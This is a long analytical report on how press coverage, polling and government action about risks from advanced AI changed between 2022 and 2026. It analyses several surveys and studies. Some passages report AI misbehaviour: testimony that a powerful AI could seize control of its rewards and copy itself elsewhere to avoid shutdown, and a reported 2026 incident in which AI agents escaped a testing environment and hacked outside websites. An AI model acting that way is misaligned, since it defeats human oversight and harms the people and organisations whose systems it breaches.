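At the start of 2022, few people mentioned advanced AI unless a pollster asked about it. By the end of 2026, the American president was arguing in public with the heads of AI companies over whether to slow its development. Attention grew unevenly over time and from place to place. News coverage of AI multiplied within months of ChatGPT's release. Public concern jumped in 2023 and then barely changed for years by the best-known measure, while more and more people named AI when asked what might end the human race. The European Union gained legal powers over the most capable models, but the United States still relied mainly on companies' promises.

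### From LaMDA to Bletchley Park

In June 2022 the *Washington Post* reported that Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, believed the company's language model LaMDA had become sentient. Google suspended him and later fired him. The story spread widely, and Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell responded by warning journalists about claims of "über-intelligence". Lemoine was worried about how people treated LaMDA and did not warn that they might lose control of it.

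OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (Sanguinetti and Palomo, 2024) cites an estimate that it had 100 million monthly users two months later, which made it the fastest-growing consumer application up to then.

On January 25, 2023, the British House of Commons Science and Technology Committee began an inquiry into how to govern AI. Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford, and Michael Cohen, a doctoral student there, gave evidence. The transcript, *Oral evidence* (2023), records that the chair began by reading out three questions that ChatGPT had suggested for the inquiry. They closely resembled the committee's own, and none was about losing control of AI.

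Tracey Crouch, one of the MPs, asked Cohen about the risks AI posed to its users and to people who encountered it in everyday life. He replied that superhuman AI brought a different class of risk, which was that "it could kill everyone". He explained that a dog given treats for good behavior learns to behave well, but can help itself if it finds the treat cupboard. Someone who tried to train a bear in the woods this way would probably lose the bag of treats. Developers similarly train many AI systems by rewarding results they like. A system powerful enough to seize control of its rewards would do better by doing so than by continuing to please its trainers, and it would then use all the energy it could get to stop anyone from taking them back.

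Russell's usual example was a machine with a badly chosen objective, but the danger Cohen described could arise even if the trainers rewarded exactly the behavior they wanted. He thought governments could prevent it by banning agents that make long-term plans using a learned model of the world, while still allowing programs that only make predictions.

Some of the MPs were not convinced. Stephen Metcalfe, who co-chaired a parliamentary group on AI, suggested just pulling the plug. Cohen said this would work today, but that a much smarter system would presumably avoid raising alarm until it had copied itself onto a machine nobody knew about. Metcalfe called this "an unrealistic scenario" and moved on. Aaron Bell compared the fear to earlier fears that the particle accelerator at CERN might accidentally end the universe. Cohen answered that experts had stopped worrying about the accelerator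 after studying it closely, but that closer study of AI had not removed the danger. Osborne called the bleak scenario realistic and compared it to what people had done to the dodo, but said AI was still very far from human-level intelligence.

The 2018 House of Lords committee had largely ignored superintelligence. These MPs also doubted the warning, but they spent a good part of their opening session discussing it.

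That March the Future of Life Institute published another open letter, far more alarming than its 2015 letter. The signatories, who included Russell and Musk, called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) write in *Setting the AI Agenda* that much of the media's attention has since gone to long-term risks and human extinction. They also describe a reply from the DAIR Institute, Gebru's research organization, which wanted people to focus on concrete present harms.

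On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected researchers in the field.

MPs held their first general debate on AI on June 29. Matt Warman, a former minister who had requested it, found it "extraordinary" that there had never been one. To show how AI was already damaging public trust, he told the story of a military drone that tried to kill its controller for getting in the way of its mission, then explained that the experiment had never happened and the colonel responsible for the story had misspoken. He thought the real risk was failing to seize the opportunities. Darren Jones, who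 spoke next, concentrated on jobs, inequality and training. A month after the statement on extinction, both MPs were still mainly interested in AI as an economic force.

The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had by then announced a summit, which met at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, deliberate or accidental. Their stated concerns included loss of control. The declaration was not binding. The summit also produced a plan for a regular scientific assessment of the evidence, which became the report led by Bengio.

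### What changed in the newspapers

Ryazanov and colleagues compared coverage on their 18 news sites in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. The average number of articles about AI rose from 132 to 842 a month. The share containing at least one expression of danger, such as "risk", "harm" or "warning", rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent. Such expressions also made up slightly more of the language around AI, rising from 1.76 to 2.19 percent of the frames that the software identified.

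The number of articles that mentioned some danger grew much faster than their share of AI coverage. The sites went from publishing about 50 a month (132 × 0.377) to about 377 (842 × 0.448), an increase of more than sevenfold. Roughly four fifths of that growth came from the increase in AI articles of any kind, since the sites would still have published about 317 a month if the share had stayed at 37.7 percent.

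Most of the danger language was also not about advanced AI. Ryazanov and colleagues had two people read 200 sentences with danger language from each period. One reader judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35 percent of the earlier sentences and 64 percent of the later ones, and the other's figures were similar. Much of the increase came from fraud, abuse and other specific misuses. The share of sentences about broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, from 13 to 28 percent by one reader's count and from 16 to 30.5 percent by the other's. This last group would probably include sentences about losing control of AI, along with any that mentioned "AI risks" without explaining them.

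The study ended on May 31, 2023, the day after the statement on extinction. It included coverage of the letter calling for a pause but almost none of the coverage of the statement, so it may understate how much press coverage had changed by that summer.

Bruinsma and colleagues searched Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 for opinion articles and found 74 that were really about AI. Of these, 31 were mainly about a short-term risk and 11 about a long-term one, meaning a threat to humanity's existence or another hypothetical danger. One of the 11 accused leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette. Articles of both kinds increased after ChatGPT came out, but those on short-term risks increased more.

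Very few people wrote the 11 Swedish articles on long-term risk, and one mathematician wrote or co-wrote four of them. None of the computer scientists or politicians who contributed to the 74 articles wrote about long-term risk. Classifying the articles took some judgment. One member of the team had co-written an article whose title said that scare stories about AI were hiding the real problems, and a colleague classified that one.

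Sanguinetti and Palomo tried to measure the anxiety conveyed by 1,682 headlines from ten newspapers in the United States, Britain, Spain, France and Germany. The average anxiety score rose by 10.59 percent after ChatGPT's release. It rose by 61.41 percent in regional papers, such as the *Manchester Evening News*, which had started from a lower level, and fell by 6.82 percent in national ones, such as *The Guardian* and *Le Monde*. Headlines tended to stay calmer in papers that had covered AI steadily before the release than in those that began covering it afterward.

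Their score measures the style of a headline more than its subject. A headline counts as more anxious if AI is the subject of the sentence, if AI is described as doing something human such as thinking, or if the headline asks a question, addresses the reader or refers to the future. Only one of the nine ingredients covers dangers, and it doesn't distinguish machines escaping human control from job losses or discrimination. "Will ChatGPT do your homework?" could therefore score as more anxious than a sober headline about extinction. Scores fell in both groups of newspapers from March 2023, the month of the letter calling for a pause, when a measure of attention to advanced AI should have risen.

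National papers took AI seriously, according to two researchers who examined *The New York Times*, the Dutch paper *De Volkskrant* and Brazil's *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarizes their work. Writers in all three papers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. They also tended to treat AI's arrival as inevitable and only its direction as undecided, which one of the researchers, João Magalhães, thought served the interests of large technology companies.

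All four studies end in 2023. They show that the press became much more interested in AI and somewhat more alarmed by it, but they don't cover how often newspapers wrote about losing control of AI in 2025 or 2026.

### What changed in public opinion

Two series of American surveys cover nearly the whole period. Pew Research Center has repeated its 2021 question about concern and excitement every year. The other series comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, the Dutch campaign group that counted newspaper articles about existential risk in 2021. Its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports how many people mention AI when asked to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years.

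| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Named AI among three possible causes of extinction | 7% | 12% | 15% | 24% | 34% |

Concern rose by 14 points between Pew's 2022 and 2023 surveys and has stayed within two points of that level since. The share of people who thought of AI as a possible cause of extinction nearly tripled over the same three years, but most of that increase came after April 2024, long after the first excitement over ChatGPT.

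Pew's figure held steady, but Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that concern kept climbing among adults under 30, reaching 55 percent in June 2026. Pew's question also doesn't show when someone who was mildly concerned in 2023 has become badly frightened. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a poll that asked how worried people were. In December 2025, 63 percent of registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI, seven points more than two years earlier.

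Pew's question is also about AI in daily life, so the answers reveal little about views of advanced AI. Jobs remain a more common worry. In the June 2026 survey, 71 percent of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024.

The extinction question comes closer to measuring attention to advanced AI, because respondents have to bring up AI themselves. The question still prompts them to think about extinction, though, which few people spend much time doing. Someone who lists AI third among the ways the world might end has connected AI with extinction, but may not think about it again for months.

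The figures in the second row are also much less reliable than Pew's. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 randomly recruited adults, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. The Existential Risk Observatory surveyed 300 people from Prolific, a website where people sign up to take surveys. Even if those 300 had been a random sample, the margin would have been about three points on the 7 percent and more than five on the 34 percent. The rise from 12 to 15 percent could easily be due to chance, though the rise from 24 to 34 percent probably isn't.

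Anyone can join the website, which causes another problem that a larger sample would not solve. The economist Max Roser left out all such polls in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026). In one poll he cited, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but Pew got 3 percent when it asked its own panel the same question. People on Prolific may well know more about AI than other Americans do. If the same kinds of people joined the site in 2022 and 2026, the trend could still be right even if every number in it is too high. The Existential Risk Observatory itself says that the 34 percent is not very meaningful on its own, and that some people plainly did not take its questions seriously.

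The group attributes the latest jump to faster progress in AI and to what it calls the "rogue AI summer" of 2026. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) describes some of the events. In July OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Agents from major technology companies also got into the websites of other businesses, research institutions and government agencies that year. The explanation is plausible, but nobody asked the respondents what had changed their minds. The share had also risen by nine points between April 2024 and December 2025, before these incidents.

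### How far the prompted answers moved

Polls that name the danger show much less change than polls that leave people to think of it themselves. In September 2021, 67 percent of Americans told Morning Consult they were concerned about AI becoming uncontrollable. In September 2026, according to Roser, 73 percent told Quinnipiac University they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The questions differ, so the six-point gap means little, but a large majority was already willing to express this kind of concern before ChatGPT existed.

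The Sentience Institute repeated its 2021 survey between April and June 2023 with 1,169 new respondents, who saw AI as more of a threat than the earlier group had. Support for a ban on developing sentient AI rose from 58 to 69 percent. Support for giving sentient AIs legal rights stayed almost the same, at 38 percent, so people had not just become readier to agree with any proposal in the survey. In the 2023 surveys, 63 percent also wanted a ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI) smarter than humans. Among people who thought AGI would ever exist, the median guess was that it would take two years.

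Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports that 72 percent of voters in a 2023 poll wanted slower AI development and 8 percent wanted it faster. YouGov conducted the poll for the AI Policy Institute, an organization that favors more caution. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought the results showed a gap between elite and popular opinion.

Leaving out the undecided, the share of people who thought AI was developing too fast was about five points higher in a 2026 poll than in a 2023 one. In 2023, 49 percent told the Sentience Institute that AI was developing too fast. In late September 2026, 64 percent told the Associated Press and NORC, a research center in Chicago, the same thing. That 15-point gap overstates the change because 19 percent of the earlier group said they weren't sure, while almost everyone in the later poll picked one of the three main answers.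 Without the undecided, the share was 60 percent in 2023 (49 out of 81) and 65 percent in 2026 (64 out of 99).

Polls from 2026 that seem to contradict one another need the same care. In March, Quinnipiac found that 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44 percent a year earlier, according to HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*. In May, Gallup and Bentley University found that nearly 40 percent thought AI did more harm than good. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that this was up from 31 percent, after two years of improving attitudes. Part of the gap arises because Gallup offered a middle option, which many people chose. Both polls show that opinion worsened between 2025 and 2026, while Pew's figure rose by only two points.

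An October 2026 Ipsos poll for ABC News and the *Washington Post* is more useful for judging how people rank the dangers of AI. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 73 percent of respondents saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65 percent saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, and 62 percent saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make decisions without it. Thirty-three percent saw a high risk of human extinction, the lowest share for any of the risks reported.

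It is still remarkable that a third of adults saw a "high risk" of everyone dying. That share is less than half of Quinnipiac's 73 percent, because a person can be somewhat concerned about something that "could potentially" happen without thinking it very likely. Roser wrote that most Americans believe there is a risk to humanity's survival, which is a fair reading if the risk can be small. Forty percent of Democrats called the risk high, compared with 24 percent of Republicans.

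Some people had both kinds of fear. The Los Angeles Times' report on the Associated Press poll, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), includes an interview with Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota. He worried mainly that self-driving trucks would take his job, but he also brought up *Terminator* and said he had no way to control where the technology was going.

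In a 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, 78 percent of Americans said they had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*. In early 2020, two thirds of Americans had rarely or never come across AI news on social media. The questions are too different to give a rate of growth, but attention to AI clearly became normal. Attention to the risk of extinction from AI also became common, but most people still didn't rank it highly. Even if the Existential Risk Observatory's figures are correct, about two thirds of Americans still list three other things ahead of AI.

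### What governments set up

After the Bletchley summit, the British government turned its £100 million taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The United States created a similar institute inside NIST, its standards agency. Both institutes test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and study ways to keep AI under control. This improved preparedness, because in 2021 neither government had a team of specialists whose main job was to examine the most capable models. But the institutes depend on companies for access to their models, and they can't stop a release. In 2025 both governments removed the word "safety" from the institutes' names.

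The United States also became somewhat less prepared while public awareness was rising. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

The European Union went furthest in law. Unlike the Commission's 2021 proposal, the AI Act adopted in 2024 puts special duties on companies that make general-purpose models, with stricter duties for the most capable models. The accompanying code of practice lists loss of control among the risks those companies should assess. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that, since August 2, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale in Europe and fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A regulator with these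 powers can demand answers about a dangerous model, but it still needs people who can judge whether the answers are right, which is difficult when researchers disagree about how to test for loss of control.

Members of Congress discussed advanced AI more openly than in 2021, but often as part of the rivalry with China. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on June 25, 2025, recorded in *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). The chairman, John Moolenaar, compared AI to the space race and wanted the United States to win. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, then played a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight machines that have escaped their control. He said he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people.

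Four years earlier, the research service's general introduction to AI for members of Congress had not discussed alignment. Now a congressman wanted to require it by law, although he did not explain in his opening statement how anyone would check whether a system was aligned. He also treated two different fears as one. After showing machines that no human controlled, he warned that China would dominate AGI and use it to "surveil and suppress us", which would require the Chinese government to control it.

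Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who lobbied on AI policy, told the committee that the United States was in two races, one with China for commercial and military advantage and another toward superintelligence. He described the second as "humanity against time" because people might lose control of the result. He asked Congress to set up a classified program to measure that risk, and to consider narrow talks with China if uncontrollable systems seemed close. Thomas Mahnken, a defense analyst, gave nearly the opposite advice, warning that the United States could fail if it gave in to its fears and slowed down.

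Interest of this kind was still unusual in Congress. An informal analysis after the hearing estimated that about 20 of the 535 members, or roughly 4 percent, took AGI seriously. The analyst used one AI model to search for every member's public statements and another to score them, and checked some of the results by hand. The search found nothing substantial on AI from 151 members, some of whom may have had strong views they had not published. The estimate is therefore rough. It also overstates interest in safety, because about a third of the members on the list were concerned mainly about China getting AGI first.

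### The argument over slowing down

In 2026, people inside the AI companies began asking governments to restrain the companies. In July, more than 1,100 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him.

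Amodei gave details in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wanted a law that would require risk assessments and outside tests, place government evaluators inside the laboratories, and let officials block risky training. A company that had built a much stronger model would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. He asked for less than the 2023 letter in that he opposed a general pause, but his plan would give officials permanent powers, while the letter had only asked laboratories to stop for a while.

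Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company was asking for rules that would suit it. The suspicion is reasonable, since a large company can afford evaluators and legal departments more easily than a new competitor can. But it applies to Amodei's motives and the design of his plan, not to the warning from Cohen, a doctoral student with no market to protect.

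Trump objected mainly that slowing down would help China. He had also called warnings about AI a "hoax". The Pulse of NH reported that he met technology executives at the White House in September 2026 and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. Pointer described what was apparently the same agreement as a voluntary accord between major AI companies and the White House that called for internal and external reviews. Members of both parties had also proposed laws, but Pointer wrote in October that none was likely to advance soon because Congress was in recess before the midterm elections.

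Voters supported parts of both positions. In a CBS News/YouGov poll that September, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger majority worried that people would use them to harm others. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that respondents wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it and most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. The United States could slow down and stay ahead only if China also slowed down, or if the American lead was large enough to shrink without disappearing.

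In the Associated Press poll, about 80 percent of adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to make sure that AI stays under human control, though this does not mean they supported a particular law. Otto, who wrote up the Existential Risk Observatory's December 2025 survey, had thought majority support for regulation aimed specifically at preventing extinction was still unlikely. Neither party had won the public's confidence on AI by the autumn of 2026. Pointer reported that 23 percent trusted the Democrats more, 21 percent the Republicans more and 39 percent neither.

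Trump softened his position slightly after the midterms. In November he told reporters that he did not mind "guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters.

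## Why expert concern did not become public attention

By 2020 many AI researchers thought advanced AI could end in catastrophe, and governments had heard the warnings. Yet newspapers rarely mentioned the danger and voters almost never brought it up. People have blamed divided experts, the pandemic, the press, a lack of access to the technology, rivalry among researchers, the absence of a lobby, and the reluctance of the most worried people to speak to journalists. Most of these explanations are partly right. But attention rose after 2022, so a cause that was still fully present in 2023 can't by itself explain the earlier lack of attention.

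### Experts disagreed

Officials who wanted to act on the warnings needed to know what the danger was, and experts gave them different answers. The EU's expert group could not agree on its passage about long-term concerns. A British policy professional wrote in 2019 that governments accept responsibility for a risk more readily when experts agree on it. If disagreement was the obstacle, attention should have stayed low until researchers agreed.

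Experts never settled their disagreements about catastrophic risk from AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports a 2025 survey that let respondents write down the top misconception about this risk. One answered that people rule it out as impossible. Another thought the pressing danger was corporations using AI unethically, not "evil AI destroying humanity". By then the subject had been in the news for two years. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio quarreled publicly with LeCun, with whom they had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and newspapers covered the quarrel as a story in itself.

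Researchers' beliefs about the danger of AI changed less than who was willing to state them publicly. The median researcher gave a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome in both 2016 and 2022. In 2014, the most famous people warning the public were the physicist Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla. By 2023, they included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Disagreement among experts probably restrained governments, which like to cite a consensus, but it is a poor explanation for the limited press coverage, because reporters regularly cover disputes.

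### Few people had used a capable system

In January 2024 MIRI wrote that the release of ChatGPT seemed to have shifted what many groups, including policymakers, were willing to discuss. A plausible reason is that people could now watch a machine write something like a wedding speech, instead of taking a reporter's word that it could.

Before ChatGPT, OpenAI had let people use its language models only gradually.

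| From | Who could use GPT-3 or its successors |
|---|---|
| June 2020 | Developers and researchers whom OpenAI admitted from a waiting list |
| Summer 2020 | Paying players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game built on the model |
| November 2021 | Developers in any country OpenAI served, without a wait |
| November 2022 | Anyone who signed up for ChatGPT, free of charge |

By March 2021 OpenAI counted tens of thousands of developers on its platform, which was still a tiny part of the public. Even The Guardian's editors had a Berkeley student with access enter the instructions for their GPT-3 essay.

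The timing supports this explanation quite well. OpenAI built ChatGPT from a model that had finished training in early 2022, so the technology existed for months before the public noticed it. Removing the waiting list for GPT-3 in November 2021 had also made no visible difference. Vicsek and colleagues' sample of American newspapers runs for seven months after that date and still contains only a few articles that mention a threat to humanity. Unlike ChatGPT, which answered questions, GPT-3 continued whatever text a person typed, and getting good results took practice.

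Access to AI systems also explains attention to AI in general better than it explains attention to advanced AI. Farhad Manjoo marveled at GPT-3 in 2020 but worried mainly about misuse and newspaper columnists' jobs. The share of Americans who named AI as a possible cause of extinction rose only a little in the first months after ChatGPT's release, and much more after April 2024.

### The pandemic and a crowded agenda

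In a 1972 essay on the environment, the economist Anthony Downs argued that public interest in a problem tends to go through an "issue-attention cycle" of five stages. At first the problem alarms some experts, but the public hardly notices. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, who are confident that the problem can be solved. People discover how much a solution would cost, gradually lose interest, and finally turn to something else, though any agencies created to address the problem usually survive.

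Advanced AI in 2020 looks like the first stage of Anthony Downs's issue-attention cycle, in which some experts are alarmed by a problem but the public pays it little attention. The later stages, in which public interest declines, fit less well so far, because Americans' concern about AI has not fallen since it jumped in 2023.

After interviewing officials and others involved in policy in Washington, the political scientist John Kingdon concluded in a 1984 book that three things must come together for an issue to reach a government's agenda. Officials must see a condition as a problem, somebody must have a workable proposal ready, and the politics must be favorable. Officials usually notice problems through statistics, disasters or complaints about existing programs. In 2020, no agency published a figure on advanced AI that got worse every year, no AI disaster had happened, and few people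 were writing to their representatives about it.

*Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared* is a 2023 discussion on LessWrong, a website popular with people worried about AI. One participant blamed the timing of GPT-3's release, when Covid-19 had left everyone distracted and disoriented. Another pointed out that the economy and health care had mattered far more than AGI to the average person for fifteen years. The pandemic covered only the last few of those years, so it cannot explain the lack of attention before then.

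Covid-19 does not seem to have been the main obstacle, because AI coverage in four leading outlets had been falling since 2018, before the pandemic began. Congress also produced more than three times as many documents mentioning AI in 2019 and 2020 as in the two years before, even though the pandemic began during that period.

In Britain the pandemic probably helped, because ministers were thinking about unlikely disasters when *Future Proof* presented its proposals. Kingdon described this kind of timing, in which proposals appear while politicians are paying attention to the problem.

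Newspaper editors had room to cover experts' concerns as well as biased software and facial recognition. The three American newspapers that Vicsek and colleagues studied ran only about four articles a week between them that dealt prominently with AI.

### What reporters had to go on

Reporters need an event to write about, and in AI the event was usually a company's announcement, as the Reuters Institute found in Britain. A possible loss of control decades away gives them no such event. If this explanation is right, the risk of human extinction should have made the news once companies talked about it, and it did in May 2023, when their leaders signed the one-sentence statement. Still, OpenAI and DeepMind had said for years that they were trying to build AGI, and reporters mostly used this as background, so reporters were evidently choosing which parts of the companies' message to take seriously.

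Embarrassment at sounding like science fiction may have helped keep expert concern from getting public attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that films such as *Terminator* give people a way to imagine losing control of AI, but leave them feeling that the idea belongs with superhero villains. The reassurances about *Terminator* that Dale noticed in coverage of GPT-3 fit this argument, as does the British government's remark that AGI might seem like science fiction.

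Stories that sound like science fiction attract readers, so a lack of interest probably does not explain the silence. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, which complains that the press covered AI doom far too much in 2023, gives examples. A Guardian writer reported that a piece on worst-case scenarios had five times as many readers as its companion on best cases. An essay calling for a slower race to "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the Financial Times website on the day it appeared. Readers' tastes are unlikely to have changed that much in two years, and the House of Lords inquiry had already heard how many clicks robot headlines attracted. More plausibly, serious reporters did not want to be the ones writing about killer robots, though nobody seems to have asked them at the time.

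Some journalists had never examined the effective altruism movement. In a comment on *EA will likely get more attention soon*, a May 2022 post, a journalist wrote that few colleagues had so far had reason or motivation to do so, although vast amounts of its material were public.

### The people who avoided the press

Many of the people most worried about advanced AI did not want press coverage. The Centre for Effective Altruism explained its caution about mass media in *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* (2017), which compared the media to the game in which children whisper a message down a line until it becomes nonsense. Its example was "earning to give", the idea that some people can do the most good by taking a well-paid job and donating the money. A philosopher had set out the idea in a fifteen-page paper that allowed for a person's talents and for who would otherwise have taken the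 job, but the headlines about it included "Join Wall Street. Save the world."

On this view, a bad article could do lasting damage. Suppose a lecture reaches 100 people and wins over 30, while a newspaper article reaches 10,000, wins over 100 and puts off 2,000 who would have agreed with a proper explanation. The article wins more supporters this year, but the movement has lost an audience it might have persuaded later. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Models of Community Building* concludes that caring about fidelity "pulls away" from mass media and toward conversation and detailed research.

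This advice was about effective altruism as a whole, but much of the work on AI risk depended on the movement's members and donors, who seem to have followed it. According to *EA will likely get more attention soon*, most of the movement's organizations had done little or nothing to seek coverage for several years. In *Revisiting EA's media policy*, a member recalls that he and others turned a journalist away at the door of a hotel where effective altruists were staying. The Centre had not told them to, but they knew of its articles advising against talking to journalists.

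People had further reasons to keep quiet about AI. Some feared causing panic. *Alignment is hard, communicating that is harder* describes a rough consensus in the movement that bluntness about AI risk would cause "social havoc". Others worried about information hazards, meaning true information that helps somebody do harm. According to an employee who joined MIRI later, the prevailing view there had long been that talking about how powerful AI could become would only make others build it faster.

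Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, wrote that slowing AI down had been close to a taboo subject, and collected the reasons people had given her for not trying. A campaign might slow careful American companies and leave the race to reckless ones. It would antagonize friends at AI companies, whose goodwill might matter later. It also seemed hopeless, because people found it nearly impossible to convince AI professors, let alone the public. Grace thought many of these reasons were at least somewhat wrong. Scientists had paused valuable research before, as when the first people to splice DNA agreed to a moratorium on certain experiments.

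The fear of politicizing AI safety is harder to dismiss. A participant in the LessWrong thread *Why is increasing public awareness of AI safety not a priority?* noted that the Obama administration had cut mercury pollution with little public discussion but had made little progress on carbon dioxide, which everybody argued about. Another replied that the difficulty of regulating carbon dioxide had caused the argument, since it became a public issue only when regulation threatened so many businesses and people. The reply seems right about carbon dioxide, and slowing AI would also be expensive for powerful companies, so a quiet solution like the one for mercury was never very likely.

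### A group that did the opposite

Otto Barten, a physicist and energy engineer, founded the Existential Risk Observatory in Amsterdam in May 2021 because he thought the caution was a mistake. He and his colleagues expected public awareness to bring more researchers, money and institutions to the problem. They had read social media responses to earlier articles on existential risk, in publications such as The Economist and The New Yorker, and had seen little sign of panic or despair.

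The group found academics to work with, hired a freelance publicist and sent opinion articles to newspapers. It placed two in 2021, in papers with a claimed combined readership of about 1.2 million. By 2022 a leading Dutch columnist had written about existential risk from AI, which the group took as evidence that opinion articles could lead to wider coverage.

The Existential Risk Observatory later tested whether such articles changed minds. In a study it summarized in March 2023, it showed news items and videos to 500 Americans and Dutch people, and asked them about human extinction before and after. On average, 40 percent either mentioned AI for the first time or ranked it higher among the possible causes. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent. The study may overstate these effects, because it had no comparison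 group and participants could easily guess what it was about. But the results suggest that ordinary people were not especially resistant to the argument once they heard it. MIRI's staff reached the same conclusion in 2023. They had grown used to the argument failing to persuade people in the technology industry, and had underestimated how receptive everyone else would be.

This reluctance reduced coverage somewhat, but it can't fully explain the lack of attention, because famous people had been seeking publicity for the subject for years. In *Why is increasing public awareness of AI safety not a priority?*, a member of the Observatory listed Musk, Hawking, Bostrom, Russell and Ord, at least a dozen books, and several talks with millions of views. A typical news outlet still ran perhaps a few articles a year on existential risk from AI, compared with dozens or hundreds on climate change.

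### Present harms against long-term risks

Researchers who studied present harms had their own reasons to keep human extinction out of public discussion. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that companies such as OpenAI revived the term AGI in the 2010s and later made it central to their marketing. If so, a reporter who warns that AGI might destroy the world also advertises those companies' products, and a critical reporter would do better to write about biased software, as critical reporters mostly did in 2020 and 2021.

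The best-known form of this complaint is that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already doing. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this argument into two premises: that the talk has certain effects, such as drawing investment into AI or giving technology executives more influence over regulation, and that these effects distract people from present harms. It argues that both are doubtful, because ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment and the rise in concern, and companies have shown plenty of interest in present harms that could hurt their brands. The paper accepts that an executive who discusses only imaginary future systems and plays down current ones could distract people.

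Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested the claim that warnings about extinction distract people from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a Zurich research initiative. Participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, about its present harms or about its benefits. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reported that the extinction headlines made readers more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about bias or misinformation, which worried them more throughout.

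*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes this as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far, because a person can worry about two issues at once, but front-page space and public money used for one are not available for the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but do not settle what happens to official agendas, funding and regulation. It also cites research arguing that influential policy agendas can obscure documented harms.

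The experiments also tested the reverse of the effect that could explain 2020, which is attention to present harms crowding out attention to advanced AI. There is little sign that this happened. When coverage of AI grew after ChatGPT, Swedish newspapers printed more opinion articles about both kinds of risk. The dispute between the two sides became prominent only in 2023, when the long-term side began to get serious coverage, so it looks more like a result of rising attention than a reason attention was absent earlier.

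Some people were already trying to bring the two sides together. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), a position paper, argued that existing systems could raise the danger from other sources of existential risk. For instance, a recommendation algorithm that spreads lies about vaccines could make a severe pandemic harder to stop. A researcher could study that algorithm without deciding whether superintelligence is possible.

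### Nobody stood to gain

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot at stake organize more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. Preventing an AI disaster decades away would benefit nearly everyone, including people not yet born, while the cost would fall on a few companies. Olson's theory therefore predicts much stronger lobbying for building AI than for restraining it.

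Unlike present harms, advanced AI had no victims to protest against it. The students whose grades Ofqual lowered, for example, knew who they were, had lost something specific and could march within days. Even in 2023, a participant in *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared* saw no openly anti-AI lobby "with any serious strength", though he thought one could attract millions of supporters.

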